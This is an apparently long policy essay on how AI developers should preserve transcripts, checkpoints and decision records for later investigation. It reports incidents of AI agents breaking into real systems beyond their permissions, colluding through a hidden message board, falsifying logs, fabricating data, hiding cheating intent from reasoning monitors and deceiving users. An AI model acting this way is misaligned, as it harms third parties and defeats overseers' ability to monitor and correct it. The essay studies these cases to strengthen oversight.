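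The protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may exclude an engineer who notices a danger by chance, although general whistleblower laws may still protect that engineer. A tester who found GPT-4o's tone slightly off would have had no catastrophic risk to report. Neither state sets a retention period for the concerns or the responses. An early version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employees' rights, but the final law has none.

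### The case for fuller documentation

Kierans and colleagues propose that developers document safety measures throughout development, along with every capability they discover, including unexpected ones. Each major release would need a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. They also want the US standards institute, NIST, to strengthen its voluntary guidance on AI risk so that companies record how and why they traded one risk against another. Recording these trade-offs would help fill the gap in the state laws, although a company could still describe a trade-off without naming the people who opposed it.

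US courts could arguably already give standards such as NIST's guidance some legal force. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a judge might find that an AI developer should have followed NIST's guidance whatever its competitors did. But negligence law applies only after someone has been harmed, and a claimant would still have to show that poor safety practice caused the harm, so it is a weak way to make a company keep records of near misses.

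Developers' first objection is the burden of keeping records. Kierans and colleagues concede that documentation may slow development at first, but point to aviation, where strict software records have helped to win the trust of regulators and the public. They think the burden is smaller than critics suggest, but they do not estimate it. It probably depends on the type of record. Keeping the messages and test results that a launch has already produced should be cheap for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Writing a full safety case takes time from the people who understand the model best, often just before a deadline.

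Trade secrets are a stronger reason to restrict access to records than to allow their deletion. Under SB 53, a developer may already withhold a trade secret from the public but must keep the information for five years. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving governments details of training and planned models, while giving other developers and independent experts only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap, because a technique for making a model safer may also be commercially valuable. Even a well-protected archive can leak, so the most sensitive files, such as model weights, need tighter security than the minutes of a launch meeting.

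Companies may worry most about liability. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation protects responsible developers, and cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that it could reduce a company's liability. That is plausible for a company whose records show that it took care, but one that overruled its testers without a good reason would be safer with no record of it, as the tobacco companies' papers suggest. Kierans and colleagues would cap liability for developers that earn a safety certificate, basing the cap on the one for US nuclear operators. This might persuade some companies to keep better records, but those with the most to hide would have the least reason to apply for a certificate. A legal duty to keep records would work on those companies too if the penalty for destroying records was larger than the damage the records could do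 in court.

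## Which records of training and incidents would an investigator need?

A legal duty to keep technical records would need a list of them. The questions that an investigator is likely to ask suggest one.

| Question | Records that help to answer it | How they get lost |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | Lists of data sources, filtering code, samples of what the filters removed | Websites change, and nobody keeps the rejected material |
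| What did staff actually run? | Code, configuration files, software versions, network settings | Engineers overwrite old settings, or record only the intended ones |
| What behaviour did training reward? | Training tasks, scoring rules, dates of every change | Engineers repair a faulty task without saving the old version |
| What was the model like at the time? | Checkpoints and the software needed to run them | Staff delete them to free up storage |
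| What had tests shown? | All results, including those of failed and abandoned tests | Staff keep only the results they report |
| What did the model do? | Transcripts | Software deletes them on schedule, or nobody can find them |
| Who or what had access? | Access logs, permissions, lists of credentials | Several users share one credential |
| Who noticed a problem, and when? | Alerts, tickets, messages, incident timelines | Staff write the timeline afterwards, from memory |

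An investigator would need records of failed tests, which are easy to discard because nobody plans to publish them. Such records helped OpenAI explain why its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI could calculate that percentage only because it still knew which tasks its models had always failed.

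A developer that fixes or removes faulty training tasks should save the original versions, because those shaped the model. When Anthropic investigated break-ins by its own models, it found that some of the tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5 could not be solved in the intended way. The model sometimes guessed passwords or made up data instead, and reasoned that this was acceptable in a simulation. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many such tasks.

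### How Anthropic found a break-in from January

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a Claude model must find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had got into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

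When Anthropic published this account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the July search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. In January, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system. The July account had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic says it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many.

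It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic could find the January run because it had kept the transcript for at least six months without knowing that it mattered. A rule that deleted test transcripts after six months would have destroyed it before August. OpenAI's normal 30-day retention period for user content would have destroyed evidence of the April incidents as well.

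The transcripts had been kept, but the July search missed some of them. All four incidents happened in tests that Irregular had built, so a complete register of test runs, sorted by supplier, would have led staff to the January incident. To be useful, the register would also need to record what each machine could actually reach when the run began. Everyone believed that these tests had no internet access, so a register of intended settings alone would have repeated the mistake.

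Even the larger search answered only one question. Someone who later wanted to know whether models had lied to their testers would need the transcripts themselves, not just a list of the flagged ones. Claude also did much of the reading, and Anthropic acknowledges that its staff could not check every judgement by the AI graders it used in the investigation.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. A developer with badly organised records therefore finds out later and can report later without breaking the law. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring developers to search their test transcripts at fixed intervals.

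Published accounts of an incident also change. Anthropic's September report at first misstated how long a malicious software package had stayed online, and stated that one model had penetrated several systems when it had penetrated only one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that the models had not "escaped" their test environment. An investigator who wants to know what the public or a regulator believed on a given day needs the version from that day.

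### What OpenAI noticed in May

OpenAI had many records of its agents' activity before the Hugging Face break-in, and some of its staff had seen the warning signs. The agents were supposed to work separately, but from 12 May they used an internal software store to leave notes for one another. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the store to exchange these notes, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

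OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a second warning, an alert from a security tool on 27 June. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post, published on the same day as the report, lists 16 events but not this alert.

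By 4 July the agents had overloaded the store and it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and later rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

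The wipe probably destroyed less evidence than it might seem. OpenAI preserved the compromised system's storage when taking it offline on 5 July, and the notes should also appear in the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. But security teams, who rightly want to remove an intruder's tools and reset the machines, can easily forget to copy a system first when they rebuild it in a hurry. The reset procedure should therefore include a step for saving a copy.

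Records from the people who saw the board before July are harder to recover. An investigator would need to know what the team wrote in May and whom it told, why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and whether whoever opened the incident on 5 July could have found either earlier report. If both reports and the July incident had been entries in one incident register, linked by the name of the affected system, the leaders might have learned of the board before testing resumed.

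OpenAI's blog post concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report says only that they "could have". Earlier drafts of the two documents might show whether the difference was deliberate.

OpenAI also commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Investigators therefore cannot use their 91-page analysis to check OpenAI's account of May and June, when staff had the best chance of preventing the break-in.

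The incident has no obvious starting date. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials that month, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July break-in. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, instead treats the events of May to July as connected. If a developer preserves only the records from the dates it has chosen for an incident, nobody can later check whether those dates were right. It would be safer to preserve records from the first related signal onward, including records of activity that looks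 unconnected.

The panel relied on what the two companies had disclosed, METR's investigation and wider research. It notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Records from other organisations can also fill gaps in a developer's own, and OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records helped to explain each other. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

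Access logs might have been less useful within OpenAI because, before July, many research jobs used the same credential for the software store. A log that identified users only by credential would show that some agent had written a note, but not which one.

### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers store it in the transcript. This reasoning is much weaker evidence of why a model acted than Brockman's diary is of what he thought in 2017.

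Anthropic made this mistake in its July account of the three incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen real systems ran it. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the account stated as fact that Claude believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model said.

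By then, its researchers had run several experiments with the transcript. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action on its own. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, but in the original run the model had clearly reasoned its way to that conclusion for only about 1% of actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the long task had changed how it interpreted what it saw.

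The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding evidence that the internet was real. Its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11% without the added evidence, but the share in which it acted outside the test anyway stayed at about 45%. In another experiment, they stopped the run at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It answered yes 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note.

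These results show that the model's stated belief was a poor guide to what it would do, but they don't show that it was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and an unambiguous statement that a host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found only weak hints of unstated doubts. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

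The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts after a run. When Anthropic tested whether the monitor would have caught the incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A human investigator reading thousands of confident statements about a simulation might be swayed too. Transcripts should therefore store the reasoning separately from the actions and their results, so that a reader can judge what happened before reading the model's explanation.

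A second conclusion from July also looks weaker now. An unreleased research model had attacked a real company's system and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign, but warned that its evidence came from only three incidents. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The transcript accurately recorded the stop, but a reader could not tell from it how unusual that was.

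Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that was trained on programming tasks and penalised when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Someone who had only the transcripts might have concluded that the model had become more honest. An investigator needs the scoring rules from training, including any penalty on the reasoning itself, to judge how far to trust the reasoning.

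Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it helps investigators find incidents and see what information the model had. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An investigator should check such passages against actions, network logs and reruns before drawing conclusions about motive. Such checks may become more important, because the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that agents may become better at hiding their activity as they grow more capable.

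When a transcript becomes too long for the model to process, software may condense the earlier part, and the model continues from the shorter version. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run, and the model's answers about real-world harm changed abruptly after the second time. A complete transcript would include each condensed version and the text it replaced, so that a reader can see which text the model had at each point.

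### What it would cost to keep everything

Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would take up about 96 terabytes if they averaged 200 kilobytes each. That average is an assumption, and some runs are much longer. One of the incidents involved more than 2,000 actions. Even at an average of two megabytes, the transcripts would take up just under a petabyte (1,000 terabytes).

A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints need about two petabytes. To resume training exactly where it stopped, a developer also needs the running averages that the training software uses to adjust the weights. With one common method, these and a more precise copy of the weights add about 12 bytes per parameter.

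| What the developer keeps | Size | Yearly cost at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts at 200 kilobytes each | 96 terabytes | About $23,000 |
| 1,000 checkpoints, weights only | 2 petabytes | About $480,000 |
| 1,000 checkpoints that can resume training | 14 petabytes | About $3.4 million |

Keeping three copies would triple the cost, and slower storage for rarely used files would greatly reduce it. A company that can afford to train such a model can easily afford to store the transcripts. Storing the full checkpoints costs enough that the company may question whether it needs all 1,000.

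Reading the transcripts could cost far more than storing them. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), a 200-kilobyte transcript contains 50,000 tokens. If an AI model reads a million tokens for $1, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic escalated would cost about $460,000 to read, and all 481 million about $24 million. These rough figures explain why Anthropic scanned for web addresses first, and suggest that a developer should spend some of its budget on labeling transcripts well, which would make every later search cheaper.

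The better arguments against keeping every record concern privacy and security. A transcript of a break-in may contain stolen passwords and the personal data of people unconnected with the developer. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user records from a real company. Anthropic has published only the Mythos 5 transcript, with some redactions, and in July it withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Ordinary users' chats raise the same problem on a much larger scale, and a developer has less reason to keep them for accountability.

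### What to discard

An investigator can use a random sample of transcripts to estimate how common a behaviour is. For example, Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. A random sample of a million episodes would contain about 250 such cases, enough for a reasonable estimate.

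Sampling is a bad way to preserve evidence of rare events. The four incidents involved seven runs among about 481 million. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had a 1% chance of keeping the January run and about a 7% chance of keeping at least one of the seven.

A developer could therefore decide which transcripts to keep based on what the model was able to do. It should keep every transcript of a safety test, and of any internal run in which an agent had real permissions or could use a network. Routine training runs are far more numerous, so it could keep a random sample of their transcripts and everything its monitors flag. It should wait before deleting the rest, because later monitors may catch more. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of old runs with a monitor it had improved with hindsight, and found that the more elaborate kinds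 of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

This division depends on the developer knowing which runs could reach a network, and Anthropic was wrong about that. Lightweight network logs for every run, including those thought to have no connection, would offer some protection against such mistakes.

A developer can delete most of the 1,000 checkpoints. Those that staff tested, released or connected to tools are worth keeping, as are those from just before and after a change to the data or the rewards. A rule covering only finished models would be too narrow, because the January break-in involved an early checkpoint. That checkpoint may also fall outside Anthropic's promise to preserve the models that it releases or uses significantly within the company.

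Copyright and privacy law may prevent a developer from keeping all the training data it collected. It can still keep the source lists, the filtering code and a restricted sample of what each filter removed, so that an investigator can see what the filters did.

### Should retired models stay runnable?

Anthropic needed working copies of the models, not just the transcripts, to do the reruns that led it to revise its account. An investigator in 2040 who wants to repeat the experiments will need the weights of Mythos 5 and a way to run them.

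Testing the weights alone may give a misleading answer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A developer should therefore preserve the instructions, tools, safeguards and settings along with the weights. It also needs software that will run on future hardware, or the files could become unreadable, as the Smithsonian's index tapes did.

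A company could store a retired model's files offline and load them once a year to check that they still work. It would not need to keep the model available to the public. Rerunning the model might not reproduce what originally happened, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the websites it once visited will have changed. Researchers would have to run the model many times and simulate parts of its surroundings, as Anthropic did.

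Some models are dangerous to keep. In July, OpenAI stopped all use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed its remaining copies elsewhere. Anyone who stole the checkpoints would have a capable hacking tool, but destroying them would remove the best means of testing OpenAI's explanation of the incident. Restricted storage is the better choice as long as the company can protect the checkpoints and reruns them only on isolated machines.

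Records of rejected model versions can be as informative as records of released ones. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as accepting that a task was impossible. The second left them out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic's tests at the time showed a small decline in the second version, within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

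Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. It trained a new version from a checkpoint saved in the middle of training, using a wider set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic could not have made this comparison without the checkpoint. The saved files can show how the versions differ, but not who preferred the second or whether anyone argued for the first.

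## How should safety deliberations and dissent be recorded?

Anthropic could have answered those questions about Mythos 5 with a decision record, a document written before a decision takes effect that states the evidence, the objections and who decided. *Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 paper, presents a decision record designed for AI developers. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they may benefit if developers adopt it.

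### What the record contains

The proposed record includes the sources of the evidence, any challenges made before the decision and who made them, the name of the person who decided, whether the decision was still reversible, and its eventual outcome. It also shows whether that person accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. The challengers should be people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

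The paper proposes that the record name one person as the decider, even if a committee discussed the matter. This is meant to keep responsibility from disappearing into the committee, though one person is not expected to answer for the failure of a whole institution. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, with its "we decided to launch the model", would not meet this requirement. The fax that approved the Challenger launch would fail the second requirement, to record objections, because it left out those of the engineers.

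The record has two versions, and a supervisor reads the full one. In the paper's scheme, the supervisor is an independent team inside the company, with funding the company does not control and the power to halt certain actions, such as a release. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but according to the paper, they would have no power to stop anything. Until a developer accepts a supervisor, no outside reader of the full version will have any authority over the company.

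The public reads a summary, which states that a record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The evidence and the objectors' names stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it. A developer may keep a record's contents secret for a stated reason and period, but must disclose that the record exists. This rule would have helped the committee on radiation experiments, which often could not tell whether a file was lost or had never existed.

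### Earlier choices and standing instructions

Hundreds of decisions may precede a release, and they may already have settled most of what matters. *Who Can Say No?* therefore calls for records of these earlier decisions too, such as which training environments a developer filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it removed the boundary-respecting tasks from the second version of Mythos 5. OpenAI's on-call staff made another on 27 June 2026, when they advised that the ExploitGym test could continue. A file that recorded only release decisions would omit both.

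If a developer wrote 300 records for each model, and each took four people two hours, the work would take 2,400 hours, or a little over one person's working year. A frontier developer has enough staff for that, but people who fill in hundreds of forms tend to start copying the last one. A developer would do better to write full records for releases, changes to what training rewards, and the removal of safety tests, and a few lines for each of the other decisions.

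The paper also covers standing instructions to AI agents, which an agent can keep carrying out long after the person who gave them has moved to other work. The agent stores the instruction but not the reason for it. The paper proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figures as rough.

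A separate monitoring system has to keep each agent's log, because the agents that OpenAI was testing in July falsified theirs. Frontier developers run too many agents to register each one by hand, but they could make one entry for each instruction and link the transcripts of all its runs to that entry. For the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an entry would have shown who owned the test, what its agents were supposed to have access to, and when someone last had to renew it.

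### The papers that auditors must keep

People who write a decision record can leave out whatever embarrasses them, so an investigator also needs the documents behind it. Rule 2-06 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already requires auditors to keep such documents, including those that contradict their conclusions. Congress ordered this in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The rule's current text is in *Retention of audit and review records*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

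An accountant who audits a listed company must keep the relevant records for seven years after finishing the audit. These include working papers, as well as memos, letters and electronic messages connected with the audit that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. The accountant must keep them even if they contain information on a significant matter that is inconsistent with the final conclusions. The rule expressly covers records of how the auditors consulted on or resolved differences in professional judgement.

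The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, issued in 2003, explains how the agency chose this wording. The first draft of the rule required auditors to keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. An association of state accountancy boards supported the draft because state lawyers had often complained that they received only the documents that backed the final report. Accounting firms objected that the phrase could cover every typing error and passing remark, and one commenter feared that it would deter auditors from asking legitimate questions. The SEC dropped the phrase and limited the duty to significant matters. Auditors may now discard superseded drafts, duplicates and voicemail messages, unless these contain information on a significant matter that is contrary to the auditor's conclusions.

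The rule protects a contrary document once it exists but does not require anyone to write one. The auditing standards of the time addressed this by giving an assistant who still disagreed after consulting colleagues the right to record the disagreement. The firm then also had to document the basis for its final decision.

A similar rule for AI developers would treat the safety review before a release as the audit, and the finding that a model is safe enough as the final conclusion. The developer would keep the results of failed tests, testers' warnings, memos from researchers who disagreed, and the messages in which staff resolved the disagreement. An employee could add a signed objection to the record, and whoever made the decision would have to answer it in writing. The seven years should start when the developer withdraws the model, because people may use a model for years after its review.

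An auditor, however, belongs to a separate firm whose files a regulator inspects, while most people who review a model's safety are employed by the company that wants to sell it. The rule would therefore have to bind the developer as well as any outside testers, and someone would need the power to inspect their files.

Deciding what counts as significant would also be harder for AI developers than for accountants, who have long experience of what can distort a balance sheet. When testers said that GPT-4o felt slightly off, few people would have called the remark significant. The SEC also does not require auditors to keep records of changes in preliminary views that rest on incomplete information, and a developer could use a similar exception to delete the testers' doubts. Keeping all the messages from a review and letting investigators judge their significance later would be safer.

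### A decision record for GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The case is a fairly easy test of public sources because the company had made a cautious decision and was willing to explain it.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons for shelving the model: it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International,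 2026) adds that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

| Field | What these public sources answer | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Worse than its predecessor on two evaluations | The scores, the pass mark and who ran the tests |
| Prior challenge | Researchers raised concerns | Their names, their words, the dates, and whether anyone argued for release |
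| Decider | Jain explained the decision in public | Who made it, and who could have overruled it |
| Reversibility | OpenAI kept the base model and could reconsider | What would have to change first, and whether staff went on using the model |
| Outcome | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra |

Without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell how badly the model did. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but "high levels of deception" suggests a wide one. Part of the comparison is public, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the predecessor, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. But OpenAI's online hub, *Deployment safety*, covers models the company has deployed, so it has no routine occasion to publish results for a model it shelves.

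On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in its list of corrections to GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It also added the model's results on the new versions. Six days later, it shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. An investigator would need to know whether Jain was comparing the two models on the old tests or the new ones.

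The missing arguments for release matter as much as the researchers' names. Jackson points out that OpenAI scrapped the model just before its annual event for developers, when doing so would hurt the company. Somebody may have argued that extra monitoring would make the model safe enough. A good record would preserve that argument too, because dissenters sometimes favor less caution, and they are sometimes right.

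The decision was easy to reverse, since a company can release a withheld model later. It is less clear whether the decision also covered use inside the company, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring. A model too deceptive to release to customers could still be running on the company's own systems, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been.

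The last field could only be filled in after September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". If OpenAI added the test because of what it had found in GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision record would be the natural place to note the connection.

### Which version of the bar?

Developers assess models against policies that change over time. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. An investigator could easily judge the September decision by the wrong version. Each decision record should cite the dated version of the policy that applied, and the developer should keep every version.

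Anthropic publishes such a history for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording of each goal, the dates of any changes and the reasons for them. One goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In February 2026 the company planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. Readers can compare the two versions and see that the 90 days may now start later.

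Anthropic retired that goal in October, 18 days after its target date, and acknowledged that it had not tested its safety arguments as extensively as it had intended. The old wording is still online, so anyone can check that the company had intended to test them "thoroughly".

Another goal concerned data retention. Anthropic finished an internal report on the subject in March and committed to either publishing a new goal by 11 May or announcing that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one, explaining that it was already running a major project to improve its retention practices for some future models and that a public deadline would not help.

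These entries show when and why Anthropic changed its mind, but not who proposed or opposed each change. They are a good model for the public summary of a decision, but much less useful as evidence of the deliberations.

### Do people speak less frankly on the record?

The usual objection to recording deliberations is that people stop saying what they think. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of Federal Reserve governors and regional bank presidents that sets US interest rates.

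*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) explains how the evidence arose. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, found out and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all new ones after a five-year delay. Economists could therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that verbatim records were kept.

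Greenspan had told Congress that committee members tried out half-formed ideas and rejected many of them. He warned that if they had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) models how members who worry about their careers would behave in private and in public, and tests the model on the committee's deliberations. Members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chair after 1993. This before-and-after comparison supports Greenspan, but the economy was also changing, so members may have had less to disagree about.

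Hansen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy, but newcomers have more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions, so publication should affect them more. The researchers measured how much each person said and used software that sorts text into topics by which words occur together. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately: the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and the discussion of interest rate policy, which is more spontaneous.

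Across the whole committee, meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members used more numbers. In the first discussion, newcomers covered more topics and used more numbers than before, relative to their experienced colleagues, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. In the second, they interrupted less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language.

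To weigh these effects against each other, the researchers measured how far each member's topics spread to other speakers. After 1993 the newcomers had more influence by this measure, particularly on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is encouraging, but the measure tracks whose topics other people took up, not whether the committee made better decisions.

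Voting records are harder to interpret. Calomiris (2020) argues that the committee now settles embarrassing disagreements outside its meetings. By his figures, governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, about five and a half a year, but only four in the following 20 years. The regional presidents' dissents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6, so the transcripts alone can't explain the governors' much steeper drop. The governors' closer relationship with the chair may also have contributed.

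Votes are a poor measure of disagreement. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025), Fed policymakers disagree widely in discussion but seldom in votes, and the final decision has usually followed the chair's preference. If a developer recorded only its launch committee's votes, the record would probably show mostly unanimous approvals.

These findings are useful to an AI developer even though most safety testers, unlike central bankers, are not senior public figures. A tester is more like the newcomers on the committee, with a career still to build and a boss at the meeting. The remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off was the kind of half-formed thought that Greenspan wanted to protect. A tester would be most likely to keep quiet in an unscripted meeting just after a senior colleague had spoken in favour of launching.

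A developer could therefore ask each reviewer for a short written assessment before the meeting, with space for doubts that the reviewer cannot yet support with evidence. This would encourage the preparation that Hansen and colleagues found, and reviewers would commit to a view before hearing their boss's. The record of the meeting itself would need only a summary of the arguments, the decision and the answers to each objection. A verbatim transcript would add some detail but might push the real discussion into private conversations, or into chats that are automatically deleted, as many of Google's were.

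### Delay, protected names and legal shields

A delay of a few years before publication may not answer the objection. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed their behaviour even though transcripts were published only after five years. Most of them could expect to be working, or at least to care about their reputations, when the transcripts came out. A delay of several decades should change behaviour less, but nobody has tested this on the committee, and such a long wait would make the records useless to a court.

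Another reply is to protect names, as *Who Can Say No?* proposes for people who object. NASA has long run a scheme in which pilots report their own mistakes and near misses. It removes identifying details before anyone else can use the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The scheme can hide one pilot among many thousands, but if only three people at a developer test models for deception, their colleagues will know who wrote an objection even if the name is removed.

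Hiding an employee's name from the public also does little to protect them from the person they are most likely to fear, usually a manager who has already read the objection. The paper compares its answer to a cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker may pull to stop production without punishment. A developer would need a similar rule against retaliation, and the supervisor could later check objectors' pay and promotions. The company still could not promise complete secrecy, because a subpoena like Alabama's can require it to name the objectors.

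The law can also limit how people use a record. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in the United States, and a federal statute bars anyone from using any part of its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The Board can therefore state the probable cause of a crash without helping either side win damages. But the Board's regulations still allow litigants to use its investigators' factual reports, and litigants can still obtain an airline's maintenance records and internal emails through discovery.

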